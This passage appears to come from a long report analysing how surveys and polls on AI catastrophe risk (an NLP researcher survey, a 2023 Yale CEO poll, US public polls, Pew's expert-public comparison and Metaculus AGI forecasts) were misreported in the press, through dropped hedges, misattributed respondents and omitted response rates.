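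| Improve the News | "36% of Researchers Fear" | Agreement with a statement became fear |
| IT-Online | "credible AI experts believe that AI will cause" | NLP researchers became "credible AI experts", and "could" became "will" |

The AI Index can't have started the practice of calling the respondents "AI researchers", since headlines were already using such phrases seven months earlier. Its editors may have copied the practice or arrived at it on their own, because most people don't know what "NLP" means and "AI researchers" is the obvious replacement for "NLP researchers". The Index could have caused the error of calling the poll a Stanford survey, which could only have begun after Stanford published the figures.

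### Are NLP researchers AI researchers?

The obvious defence of these reports is that NLP is a branch of AI, so NLP researchers are AI researchers, and Felton and the others said nothing false about the people who answered. The statement respondents were asked about referred to "AI or machine learning systems", so they knew they were giving an opinion on AI in general.

A stronger version of the defence is that the systems that worried people by April 2023 were language models such as ChatGPT, and NLP researchers study language. Michael and colleagues included a section on AGI because large language models had revived the debate about it. In their survey, 39% of respondents said they had worked on machine learning for NLP in the previous three years, and 28% said they had worked on language generation. For a reporter choosing one group of AI researchers to ask about the dangers of the latest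 systems, NLP researchers would have been a sensible choice, and probably a better one than robotics researchers.

Even if all of this is true, headlines about "a third of AI researchers" can still be wrong, because a survey of one subfield can't show how common an opinion is in the whole field. "AI researchers warn of catastrophe" is accurate if some AI researchers do, but whether "a third of AI researchers" is accurate depends on what the whole field thinks. Similarly, if a newspaper polled only cardiologists and a third expected a new heart drug to fail, it would be wrong to report that a third of doctors did, even though cardiologists are doctors and know more than other doctors about heart drugs.

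Much of AI research is outside NLP. Stanford HAI names pattern recognition, machine learning and computer vision among the topics that dominate AI research, but doesn't name NLP. The Index's acknowledgments list people from twelve AI conferences who helped with its attendance data. Those conferences cover subjects such as robotics, computer vision and automated planning, and none is an ACL conference. The NLP survey's whole target population came from ACL publications.

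The absence of other subfields matters because AI researchers don't all seem to think alike, even within NLP. Michael and colleagues' survey found that 61% of respondents in the United States thought a language model could understand language, against 31% in Europe. Academics and people in industry were 24 points apart on the influence of private firms. With differences this large between people who go to the same conferences, there is little reason to assume that computer vision researchers would have given the same answer on catastrophe as NLP researchers did, and they might have been more worried or less.

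The argument from language models is also weak because studying these models is different from building the biggest ones. Stanford HAI counted 32 significant machine learning models produced by industry in 2022 and three produced by universities. Most of the survey's respondents were academics, so it would be wrong to read the 36% as second thoughts among the people who built ChatGPT. The respondents may still have understood the technology very well, and some academics see dangers that company staff prefer to overlook.

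An article can call the respondents "AI researchers" if it goes on to say which ones, but "a third of AI researchers" is a misattribution. With a response rate of 5%, even "a third of NLP researchers" is a stronger claim than 327 self-selected people can support. The AI Index and the articles by Felton and Bove most needed to mention that rate, and all three leave it out.

### The errors that remain

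Stanford HAI didn't strictly exaggerate by dropping "plausible" when it reported the 36% figure, so the usual criticism of such reports, that they omit the word, is weaker than it seems. Taken literally, "AI could cause a catastrophe" is easier to accept than "it is plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe", because someone can think a thing is possible and still find it far-fetched. If the survey had used the shorter sentence, more than 36% might well have agreed.

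But readers usually take "could" in a headline to mean "might well". The original statement also had two hedges, "plausible" and "could", so a writer who dropped one still had the other. The Index kept only "could", and when Atlas VPN changed that to "will", it turned an opinion about what is conceivable into a prediction.

The defence of the relays doesn't justify the word "will". The respondents, whatever one calls them, didn't say that AI will cause a catastrophe, and no question in the survey would have let them say so. The claim that 36% "don't mean that as a positive" is nearly as bad, because it contradicts the overlap between optimism and worry that the survey team had published.

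Wrongly crediting Stanford with the survey makes the result seem more authoritative and makes it harder to check, though it doesn't distort anyone's opinion. A reader who looks for a Stanford survey of AI researchers will find the Index, which seems to confirm the story, and may never reach the paper, which gives the 5% figure and the full statement. The missing date in Fortune distorts the meaning more, because it makes answers from 2022 look like a reaction to the events of 2023.

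The errors about regulation and nuclear science come from people guessing at what a few words in a chart meant. The AI Index could easily have prevented them by printing the full statement under the chart on page 337. The Jerusalem Post would then have had no reason to guess that the chart referred to a nuclear catastrophe.

An accurate headline can also be short. A forum post about the survey is titled *Survey of NLP Researchers*, with the subtitle "NLP is contributing to AGI progress; major catastrophe plausible". This heading names the right group and keeps the key word, "plausible", and it is shorter than Felton's headline. The forum's readers already knew what NLP was, but most Fortune readers did not. For them, "a third of language-AI researchers in a survey" would have been enough.

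## The Yale CEO Summit poll of June 2023

The 42% comes from an online event about AI for business leaders, held on 12 June 2023. It was the 134th CEO Summit of Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor who runs Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute. *Katherine Forrest Discusses Potential Guardrails for the Use of Generative AI*, a notice about one of the speakers, describes the summit as invitation-only and gives the title of her panel as "Guardrails That Don't Derail: Creativity vs. Catastrophe". The guests answered the poll's questions about catastrophe the same day.

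Sonnenfeld's institute gave the results to CNN as an exclusive, and Egan's report is still the main source for them. The institute doesn't seem to have published its questions. *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023), by a blogger who had attended earlier summits, lists the main points of an executive summary, and they don't include the end of humanity. The summary no longer seems to be available.

A few other sources provide a check on CNN's report. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* gives some of the same results but differs from CNN on one of them. The magazine isn't entirely independent, since Sonnenfeld writes a column for it. He also co-wrote two commentaries for Fortune that month, which add several results and quote two of the other poll questions. None of these sources quotes the question that produced the 42% result.

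### Who was on the call

Sonnenfeld told Egan that 119 chief executives had answered. They included Doug McMillon of Walmart, James Quincey of Coca-Cola, the heads of the IT companies Xerox and Zoom, and others from pharmaceuticals, media and manufacturing. Nobody has published a full list of respondents or said who gave which answer.

Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023) say in *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point* that 200 chief executives attended the summit. If that is right, about 60% of them answered the poll, compared with response rates of 5% for the NLP survey and 13% for Pew's expert survey. But nobody has said how many people Sonnenfeld invited. Because one professor chose the guests, no margin of error applies, and the poll can't describe chief executives in general, let alone AI researchers.

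A few people at the summit knew AI well. The blogger's list of participants includes Sam Altman of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor who has founded two AI companies; and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf of Google. Altman is a chief executive, so he may have been one of the 119 respondents, but those Sonnenfeld mentioned lead companies that sell groceries, soft drinks, printers and video calls.

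### What they answered

The table combines the results from CNN with those in the two Fortune commentaries. The second commentary is *True believers, profiteers, and curious creators* (Sonnenfeld, Romer and colleagues, 2023).

| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Whether AI could destroy humanity | In five years 8%, in ten years 34%, never 58% |
| Whether the potential catastrophe of AI is overstated | Yes 42%, no 58% |
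| Whether the potential opportunity of AI is overstated | Yes 13%, no 87% |
| Where AI will do most to transform an industry | Healthcare 48%, professional services and IT 35%, media and digital 11% |
| What AI could transform most in the respondent's own business | Customer service 31%, staffing and workforce 25% |
| Whether generative AI will be more transformative than the internet, the car, the aeroplane or refrigeration | A majority said no |
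| Whether the respondent's business invests too little in AI | Yes 71% |

The percentages for the three answers on destroying humanity add up to 100%, so respondents probably had no others to choose from. Someone who thought AI could destroy humanity in thirty years would have had to pick either ten years or "never", and neither matches that view. Respondents apparently couldn't say "I don't know" either, though that would be a sensible answer from a CEO who doesn't work in AI.

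The last option also seems to have combined two opinions. According to Egan, the 58% said that AI could never destroy humanity and that they were "not worried". These are different, since many people accept that an asteroid could hit the Earth without worrying about it. Chief Executive reported only that 58% were not worried, so it is unclear how many of them believed that AI could never destroy humanity.

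Sonnenfeld's institute has since offered better answer choices in a question about tariffs. Chief Executive's *At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies* prints the questions from a 2025 event in full. One asked when investments made because of tariffs would show results, with "Well past 2028" and "No results expected" as separate answers. A similar pair in the 2023 poll would have separated people who thought AI could eventually destroy humanity from those who thought it never could.

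### Fifty people, and nineteen odd answers

If all 119 respondents answered the question, 42% of them is 50 people. The 8% who said five years were nine or ten people, and the 34% who said ten years were 40 or 41.

The second question makes the poll harder to interpret. By Egan's figures, 58% of the chief executives (69 of 119) said that AI could never destroy humanity, and 58% said that the potential catastrophe was *not* overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 of them (69 + 69 − 119), or 16%, must have given both answers.

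At least 19 people gave the odd pair of answers. The number is exactly 19 only if all 50 who thought AI could destroy humanity also said the danger was not overstated. It rises by one for each of those 50 who called the danger overstated, so if ten of them did, it would be 29.

The two results don't necessarily contradict each other. Respondents may have taken "catastrophe" to mean something smaller, such as mass unemployment or widespread false information, which a person can take seriously without expecting humanity to die out. Or they may have chosen "never" because it was the only answer that let them say they weren't worried. Some may have clicked an answer between two speakers without much thought. Any of these explanations would make the 42% less reliable to quote, because it would mean that the answers depended on how respondents read a few words that the public has never seen.

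The odd answers may also come from how the poll was reported. Chief Executive gave the results of the second question the other way round, with 42% saying that AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% saying that it couldn't. If that version is correct, the same 50 people could have said yes to both questions, and the answers would be consistent.

Egan's version is more likely to be right. Both accounts agree that the question about opportunity used the word "overstated", and a matching question about catastrophe would naturally have used it too. A reporter who saw "potential catastrophe: yes 42%, no 58%" on a screen could easily have taken "yes" to mean that a catastrophe was possible. But this is a guess, and the versions differ on whether most of the executives took the warnings seriously or dismissed them.

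If Egan is right, CNN's headline could just as accurately have been "42% of CEOs say AI catastrophe is overstated," which uses the same number from the same poll.

### Why "could" is not a forecast

Sonnenfeld and his co-authors wrote that 42% had said AI "could potentially" destroy humanity within a decade. Like "plausible" in the NLP survey, "could" fits a chance of one in two or one in ten thousand. Chief executives are particularly used to the word, because the annual reports of US public companies list many things that could harm the business, from earthquakes to lawsuits. The executives who sign these reports don't expect most of those things to happen.

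For comparison, Sonnenfeld's guests at the 2025 event were asked whether winning a bid for TikTok *could* make Larry Ellison the most powerful media executive in the world, and 78% said yes. It would be wrong to report this as a 78% chance that he will be, or even as 78% of executives predicting it.

The closest thing to a forecast in the 2023 poll was the question of whether generative AI *will* be more transformative than the internet or refrigeration. Sonnenfeld and colleagues report that a majority said no. Anybody who expected generative AI to wipe out humanity within ten years should have said yes. Some or all of the 50 may still have expected it, since they were only 42% of respondents and could have been in the minority who said yes. But the result does suggest that many respondents saw AI as a big business tool with a frightening but uncertain downside.

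If the same 119 CEOs answered both questions, at least 13% of them (71 + 42 − 100), or about 15, said both that AI could destroy humanity within ten years and that their own company was investing too little in it. These views are consistent, because a retailer wouldn't make humanity safer by buying less forecasting software. But it is hard to imagine many of them saying their company invested too little in AI if they thought extinction was likely.

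*Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) reported that AI researchers in a different survey gave odds of around 5%. The 42% can't be compared with that figure because no one asked the executives for a probability.

### From "could" to "will"

CNN's headline was accurate about who had answered and kept the word "could". Other outlets began to rewrite it within days.

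Gizmodo's *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity* presented a possibility as a prediction in both its headline and its first sentence. The next paragraph used "could" and gave the full breakdown, including the 58%. Readers who got that far would have been properly informed, but people often share articles based on the headline.

The most garbled version appeared in Pakistan on 18 June. The Express Tribune's *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023) turned 42% into 42 people in its headline, when the real number was 50. The line below the headline attributed this view to a "vast majority" of chief executives, although 58% had said the opposite. The first sentence said that a large number of them believed AI "will" destroy humanity. The full breakdown came three paragraphs later.

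The newspaper seems to have copied from the technology site Futurism. Al-Sibai's article there, *42 Percent of CEOs Think AI May Destroy Humanity This Decade*, said that 13% of the executives considered the benefits of AI overstated and "the remaining 83" did not. CNN reported 87%, and 13 and 83 don't add up to 100. The Express Tribune also printed 83%. Both articles describe the respondents as coming from a diverse cross-section of Fortune 500 companies. Egan wrote only of a cross-section of business, and the summit's speakers included the heads of AccuWeather and the furniture maker Ethan Allen, both much too small for the Fortune 500.

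"This decade" is also wrong if it means the 2020s. Ten years from June 2023 is June 2033, so only the nine or ten people who answered "five years" said that AI could destroy humanity before 2030.

Some of the other changes were small. Dubai Eye's *Top CEOs fear AI could pose a threat to humanity* softened "never" to "highly unlikely", which is probably closer to what many of the 58% thought but isn't what CNN reported. DailyAI's *42% of CEOs believe that AI could threaten human survival* (2023) got the figures right but quoted Sonnenfeld as calling the outlook "indeed grim and unsettling". Egan had quoted him as saying "It's pretty dark and alarming", so someone appears to have reworded the quotation but kept the quotation marks.

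Tsipursky's opinion piece in Entrepreneur, *Industry's Top CEOs Say AI Has The Potential to Destroy Humanity*, misleads mainly by omission. Tsipursky gives the 42%, rounds it up to "nearly half of the top business leaders", and never mentions the 58%. He writes that the executives "are not alarmists. They are realists", and that they are calling for a balanced approach to AI, but none of the reported questions asked what approach they wanted. He also places the summit in the "hallowed halls" of Yale, though it took place online.

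Two weeks after the summit, Sonnenfeld and his co-authors complained in Fortune that the media had "seized upon these alarmist concerns" and ignored the variety of views among the executives. The complaint is fair, but his own institute gave CNN the number, and "dark and alarming" was his description. In his first Fortune article, a week earlier, he and Tian had left out the 42% and written about chatbots, supply chains and drug discovery.

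The NewsLink Group (2023), a publisher of trade magazines, was among those that cited that article, using it as evidence that the executives' talk was "a far cry from the apocalyptic scenarios" in the headlines. Within months, writers were citing the same summit both for and against the claim that business leaders feared the end of the world.

### Did anyone call them AI experts?

A search found no pages that give the 42% as the view of AI experts, AI researchers or the heads of AI companies. The search was not exhaustive, and somebody may well have made the mistake in a social media post or a talk. But if the mistake were common, it should have been easy to find, as the same mistake about the 36% was.

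Two Indian outlets come closest to presenting the respondents as AI experts, though neither calls them that. In *Humans at grave risk*, an article for Business Today, Saha (2023) introduces the poll by saying that the "top tech leaders of the world" see drawbacks to AI, and that "top tech CEOs" such as Elon Musk worry that it will take over. She then gives the 42%, so a hurried reader would assume that it is a share of these people. She also writes that CNN conducted the survey. Odisha TV likewise promises the views of "top tech CEOs and business tycoons", calls the poll a "CNN survey", and says that 34% "predict" a threat within ten years. But both outlets list Walmart and Coca-Cola among the companies, so readers can tell that not all the respondents run tech companies.

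The other outlets, including those that misreported everything else, correctly described the respondents as CEOs. Fischer-Lauder (2023) did so in the headline, *AI Could Destroy Humanity in 5-10 Years, 42% of CEOs Say*. *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the following year, repeats CNN's text almost word for word and keeps the word "CEOs".

This is probably because "CEO", unlike "NLP researcher", works well in a headline, so editors had nothing to gain from changing the label. Readers know what a CEO is, and a CEO worried about a product he is buying makes a better story than another worried scientist.

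The known reports of the 42% figure contain many errors, but none clearly misattributes it to AI experts under the definition used for the 36% figure. Anyone who lists the Yale poll as a standard case of business leaders being passed off as AI researchers should be able to point to an article that does this.

### The company a number keeps

An article can still give the impression that experts support a number without claiming that they do. Right after reporting the results, Egan reminded readers that AI industry leaders and academics had signed the extinction statement a few weeks earlier. He then discussed Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had recently begun to warn about the technology, in a section headed "Blowing the whistle on AI", before returning to the poll.

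All of this is true, and Hinton's warnings were relevant background. But the article moves from "business leaders" to "AI industry leaders" to Hinton and back to "business leaders", and a reader who skims it may remember only that AI leaders are worried and that the figure was 42%. Saha, Odisha TV and Tsipursky copied this arrangement. Odisha TV also wrote that the results were "in line with" the concerns of well-known tech moguls, as though one confirmed the other.

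*Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, a Fortune article by Taylor (2023), opens by saying that business leaders, technologists and AI experts are divided about the technology. The poll comes next and is the article's only measurement of opinion, so it can seem to describe how all three groups are divided. Taylor then writes that "It isn't just CEOs who are concerned" and turns to the March 2023 open letter. To her credit, she spends much of the article on a leading expert who disagreed, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

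The poll also shouldn't be counted as separate evidence from the experts' warnings, because the executives had presumably read the same newspapers as everybody else. Sonnenfeld and colleagues counted more than 200 articles in a month predicting either doom or salvation in each of the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times. If some of the 50 were worried because Hinton was worried, their answers reflect his influence and add no evidence that he is right.

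### What the poll is good for

It is still useful to ask chief executives about AI. They decide where companies use it, which jobs it replaces and how much money goes into it, and politicians listen to them. Senator Richard Blumenthal and Congressman Ro Khanna were both at the summit to talk about regulation. If 50 people with that much influence were willing to say that AI could destroy humanity within ten years, that is newsworthy whether or not they know how a language model works.

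Executives outside the AI industry may also have fewer reasons to exaggerate. Sonnenfeld and his co-authors point out that warnings of doom can be advertising for AI companies, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and attracts investment. The head of Coca-Cola doesn't gain much from such warnings, though he may have heard them from someone who does.

The CEOs' answers are most useful on subjects they know firsthand. McMillon knows better than almost anyone what Walmart does with AI, but he has no special insight into human extinction. The 71% who said their businesses were underinvesting were reporting on something they control, and the result fits the enormous sums that companies have spent on AI since. That result got very little attention. Gizmodo's writer, for example, argued instead that bosses have the power to decide whether AI destroys humanity, though the head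 of a soft drinks company probably has little influence over that.

### Later polls

Sonnenfeld has kept polling his guests, but there is no sign that he has repeated the question about destroying humanity. At the online summit in June 2024, 85% wanted stronger regulation of social media and all who voted supported a bill on children's safety online, according to Chief Executive's *New Polls Suggest Big-Company CEOs Rethinking Digital Regulation*. *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024) describes that summit at length but gives no poll result on catastrophe. At the 2025 event in Washington, 73% said American capitalism could compete with China's system in the AI race. The magazine described this as "informal polling", a description that also fits the 2023 poll.

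Another Yale forum took up the subject in Washington in September 2026. President Trump had said that week that the catastrophic danger of AI was made up, and 93% of those polled said he was wrong. *Ancaman AI Bukan Hoaks Ini Kata Bos Besar*, an Indonesian article on jabarpos.id, reports the figure, based on a Wall Street Journal report. In the same poll, 88% wanted Trump to raise cooperation on AI safety guidelines with China, and about three quarters expected that he wouldn't push for shared limits.

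The rise from 42% in 2023 to 93% in 2026 can't show that executives became more afraid of AI, because the questions and the guests were different. They may well be more worried, given what has happened in the meantime. But the question in 2023 was whether AI could destroy humanity within a set time, and in 2026 it was whether the president was right to dismiss the danger entirely. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% could answer "never" to the first, for want of a better option, and still say that Trump was wrong. Only a few dozen executives came to the 2026 forum, along with politicians such as Mike Pence and Nancy Pelosi, and the article doesn't make clear whether the politicians voted.

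## Polls of the general public, and how far experts differ from it

In the first half of 2023, when ChatGPT was new, several pollsters asked Americans whether AI might end humanity. Larger shares agreed or said they were worried than among NLP researchers (36%) or chief executives (42%). Reporting these results as expert opinion would make AI researchers look very frightened.

### Three polls of Americans

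Monmouth University (2023) polled Americans about AI in January, and YouGov did the same in April. Ipsos ran a poll for Reuters in May, and Reuters published the results in *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023).

| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January 2023 | 805 US adults, by telephone | How worried are you that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race"? | Very worried 25%, somewhat worried 30% |
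| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults, online | How concerned are you that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth"? | Very concerned 19%, somewhat concerned 27% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 US adults, online | Could the uncontrollable effects of AI be so harmful that they would risk humankind's future? (paraphrase) | Agree 61%, disagree 22% |

The first two polls measured feelings. Many airline passengers worry about a crash they know is very unlikely, so a finding that 55% of Americans are worried about AI doesn't mean that 55% expect it to kill them.

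Ipsos instead asked people whether they agreed with a statement. The table paraphrases what appears to be the company's own summary of it, quoted in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers, updated this list of public polls until January 2024. In a separate Ipsos question, 67% said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately couldn't control. If the summary is close to the original wording, the statement took for granted that AI would have uncontrollable effects, so about a third of the respondents had to judge it without having accepted its premise.

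These polls describe their target population much better than the surveys of NLP researchers and chief executives describe theirs. Monmouth University used a probability sample, so its margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 points is meaningful. (The simple formula gives 3.5 points for 805 people, but Monmouth adjusted for the sample's design.) YouGov uses a panel of volunteers, which is weaker, but it can match and weight them to census data on age, race and education, which nobody can do for AI researchers.

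Monmouth University asked the same question in 2015, when 44% were worried. Most of the rise to 55% was in the share who were "very worried", which went from 16% to 25%.

YouGov and Monmouth University seem to have found opposite relationships between age and worry about AI. In YouGov's second poll that April, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 64. In Monmouth's poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. But Monmouth also wrote in its press release that concern "decreases with age", which contradicts its own numbers. This may be clumsy phrasing, or someone may have attached the numbers to the wrong age groups, in which case the two polls would show the same pattern.

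### What the same public says when the question changes

YouGov ran its second poll because people had criticised the first. The first poll had asked about a pause in AI development, and mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", just before asking about the end of the human race. That could easily have made respondents gloomier. The second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, asked about the pause afterwards, let people say that it was impossible for AI to end humanity, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. Ten percent chose "impossible", but 46% were very or somewhat concerned, the same share as in the first poll.

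The 46% who were concerned about AI put it fifth among the nine causes in the poll, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). An alien invasion concerned 25%, and one in ten respondents were concerned about all nine. It seems that a fair number of people will say they are at least somewhat concerned about almost any end of the world a pollster describes.

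Before naming any causes, YouGov had asked about the end of the human race, and 43% were concerned. More people were concerned about AI ending it, which is inconsistent, since anyone who fears that AI will end the human race must also fear that the human race will end. The pollsters attribute this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more likely than the broader event that includes it. Mentioning AI seems to have made some people worry about extinction who otherwise wouldn't have.

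In a 2017 Morning Consult poll on AI Impacts' list, 50% agreed that AI was humanity's *greatest* existential threat and 31% disagreed. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, people who could compare AI with eight other threats ranked it behind four of them. Respondents to the 2017 poll were probably agreeing with a worrying statement about AI rather than ranking threats.

Polls that ask the public for a probability can also produce very different answers. In March 2023 the polling firm Public First asked for the risk that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. In June the research group Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median was 15%. American opinion can't have changed that much in under three months. Public First offered six options, of which 1% was the third lowest, and the choice of options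 can influence people who have never thought about a number. AI Impacts, which lists both polls, warns that either organisation may have an agenda.

The 15% is also a misleading guide to how worried the respondents were. In the same Rethink Priorities poll, only 8% said they worried "a lot" or "nearly all the time" about the negative effects of AI, while 68% worried a little or not at all. Most people would worry more than that if they seriously believed they had a 15% chance of seeing humanity die out.

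### How other writers reported these polls

Business Insider wrote that 61% of American adults believed AI "poses" an existential threat, but the respondents had agreed only that its effects *could* put humankind's future at risk. TechSpot gave the figure as "over two-thirds (61%)", although 61% is less than two thirds. The writer probably merged it with the poll's finding that 68% were concerned about the increased use of AI.

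In the Monmouth University poll, 55% expressed worry about AI, but two reports presented this as a belief. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, reported that 55% "say AI could eventually pose an existential threat". That probably understates how many people think so, because many of the 28% who were "not too worried" may also accept that it could. In the headline of *Only 1 in 10 Americans Say "AI Will Be Beneficial"*, a South Korean news article, Kwak wrote that 55% believe AI "will" threaten humanity, a prediction nobody in the poll had made. The article's text correctly says that they expressed concern.

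All four writers made clear that the respondents were Americans, and none called them experts. There is no documented case here of a public poll presented as a poll of AI researchers, but four articles are far too few to show that nobody has made that mistake.

Writers can also mislead readers about who was polled without saying anything false, as some did with the Yale poll. For example, a writer could say, "Surveys show deep unease about AI, with 61% seeing a risk to humanity's future, 42% saying it could destroy us within ten years and 36% calling a catastrophe plausible." All three numbers are real, but they come from the public, chief executives and NLP researchers respectively. If the sentence follows a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, most readers will assume all three describe experts' views. Such cases are hard to find with a search engine because they contain no wrong phrase to search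 for.

### Pew's comparison of experts and the public

Measuring how misleading it is to report public opinion as expert opinion requires asking both groups the same questions. Pew Research Center did this in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It surveyed 5,410 US adults in August, and 1,013 authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences between August and October.

According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*, the experts were hard to recruit. The first 600 emails produced very few completed surveys, so the researchers paused until the university term had begun and rewrote the invitation. They then offered a $25 gift card to a random half of another 400 people. This helped, so they offered the card to everyone from then on. Respondents had to confirm that their work or research related to AI and that they lived in the United States. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Brian Kennedy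 explains that leaving out experts abroad made the comparison with the American public more direct.

| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over the next 20 years | 35% | 15% |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
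| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 24% | 76% |
| AI is more likely to harm me than benefit me | 43% | 15% |
| I am more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| I am extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| I am extremely or very concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| I worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | about 60% | 56% |
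| I have little or no confidence that US companies will use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The difference between experts and the public on AI's impact on the country is too large for the low response rate to explain. Of the experts on the researchers' email list, 13% answered, and 56% of those were positive. For the whole list to be no more positive than the public, only about 11% of those who didn't answer could have been positive. Experts who ignore surveys may be gloomier than those who answer them, but the share who are positive is very unlikely to be 45 points lower.

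The gender make-up of the two groups doesn't explain the gap either. Men are more positive about AI than women, and the published breakdown implies that only a little over a quarter of the expert respondents were women. But among both men and women, experts were about three times as likely as the public to expect AI to have a positive impact on the country (63% against 22% for men, and 36% against 12% for women).

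The biggest gap, 52 points, is on personal benefit, where the two groups could answer differently without disagreeing about AI. People who speak at AI conferences have careers that depend on the technology, so it could easily make them richer while putting a cashier out of work. About three quarters of each group expected AI to reduce the number of cashiers. The question about the country's next 20 years is a better test of disagreement because everyone was judging the same thing.

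Experts were less hopeful than the public about jobs for truck drivers, with 62% of experts and 33% of the public expecting fewer of these jobs. This fits with another result: 51% of experts thought AI would already drive people around better than human drivers, compared with 19% of the public. Someone who is impressed by what AI can do may expect it to take more jobs in some occupations.

On policy, the public and experts agreed most closely about regulation. Majorities of both groups worried more about too little regulation than too much, and 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. These similarities are less certain than the big gaps, because even a modest difference between the experts who answered and those who didn't would change them. The overall results also don't show the split among experts over whether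 companies would use AI responsibly, in which 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence, compared with only 39% of those in private business.

That split matters because the conferences ranged from trade events, where many speakers presumably have something to sell, to an academic conference on fairness and accountability, whose authors spend much of their time studying what goes wrong. A narrower definition of "AI expert" would have produced different numbers, though probably not a sample as pessimistic as the public.

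### Would a public figure overstate experts' fears?

Reporting the public's answers as those of AI experts would make experts look more worried than they are on most of the general questions. Among the public, 51% are more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of experts. Similarly, 35% of the public are pessimistic about AI's impact on the country, compared with 15% of experts. On regulation, the numbers for the two groups are nearly the same, but reporting one group's answers as the other's would still be a misattribution. On truck drivers, the mistake would make experts look less worried than they are.

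Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2025) for US adults doesn't ask about human extinction. The nearest question asks how likely AI is to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years, and "major harm" could mean a series of fatal car crashes or the death of everyone. The list of specific concerns covers bias, impersonation, misuse of personal data, inaccurate information, people not understanding what AI can do, loss of human connection and job loss, but no catastrophe. So the study is strong evidence that experts are more hopeful than the public about AI in general, but only indirect evidence about how the two groups' views on extinction compare.

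The public's 61% can't be compared directly with the NLP researchers' 36%, because the 61% is a share of everyone polled and the 36% is a share of only those who took a side. TechSpot reports that 17% of the public were unsure. Without them, the 61% becomes about 73%, twice the researchers' figure. The public may be more afraid, but some or all of the difference could come from the wording. The NLP researchers were asked whether a disaster at least as bad as nuclear war was plausible, while the public was asked about a vaguer risk to humankind's future.

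The probability questions are even less useful for comparing the public with experts. AI researchers who answered a question about extinction or a similarly bad outcome in 2023 gave a median of 5%, which is between the public's 1% in one poll and 15% in the other. A writer could cite the second poll to show that the public was more worried than the experts, or the first to show the opposite.

We also can't assume that experts fear extinction less simply because they know the technology better. In YouGov's second poll, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. That is the reverse of what we'd expect if familiarity alone made people calmer. However, using a chatbot isn't the same as understanding one, and frequent users may be younger; younger people in that poll were also more concerned.

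The comparison between experts and the public is also two years old. AI systems have improved a great deal since autumn 2024, and either group may have changed its views, so the gaps in the table may now be larger or smaller.

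## Forecasters and mixed panels reported as experts

Some of the most quoted figures about AI come from people whose expertise is in forecasting. They earned their reputations on questions about elections, wars and epidemics, and may know no more about neural networks than someone who follows the news. Calling them experts isn't wrong, but readers who see the word in an article about AI will think of people who work on AI.

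Many of these figures come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, or from superforecasters, who are chosen for a record of accurate predictions. Others come from recruited panels, whose "experts" may include economists, policy staff and people who work on catastrophic risk.

### An open platform

According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, anyone can sign up and submit a forecast, and the site's scoring rewards people for giving their true beliefs. Metaculus describes its Community Prediction as the median of users' forecasts, weighted by recency, so people who keep updating their forecasts count for more than people who answered once and left. The site has also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to users with good records and then pushes the result towards 0% or 100% ("extremising"). "Metaculus predicts" can therefore refer to either number.

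One Metaculus question about AGI is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020). "Weakly general" has a specific meaning here. An older version of the question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, sets four tests for a single system. It must pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the maths section of a US college entrance exam, and learn to play the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. A second question, about the first "general AI system", requires a system to pass a longer and more hostile Turing test and physically assemble a complicated model car.

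On 20 June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 23 June 2028 for the weakly general system, from about 1,700 forecasters, and February 2033 for the general one, from about 1,900. The site shows the number of forecasters but not their occupations. Some are surely AI researchers, but the share is unknown.

These dates change considerably. At the end of October 2025, the medians were October 2027 and June 2033. Over the next eight months, the first date moved eight months later, so weakly general AI stayed almost exactly two years away. A later copy of Metaculus's list has September 2027 and November 2030. If a writer quotes one of these dates without saying when they looked it up, the article may be out of date within weeks.

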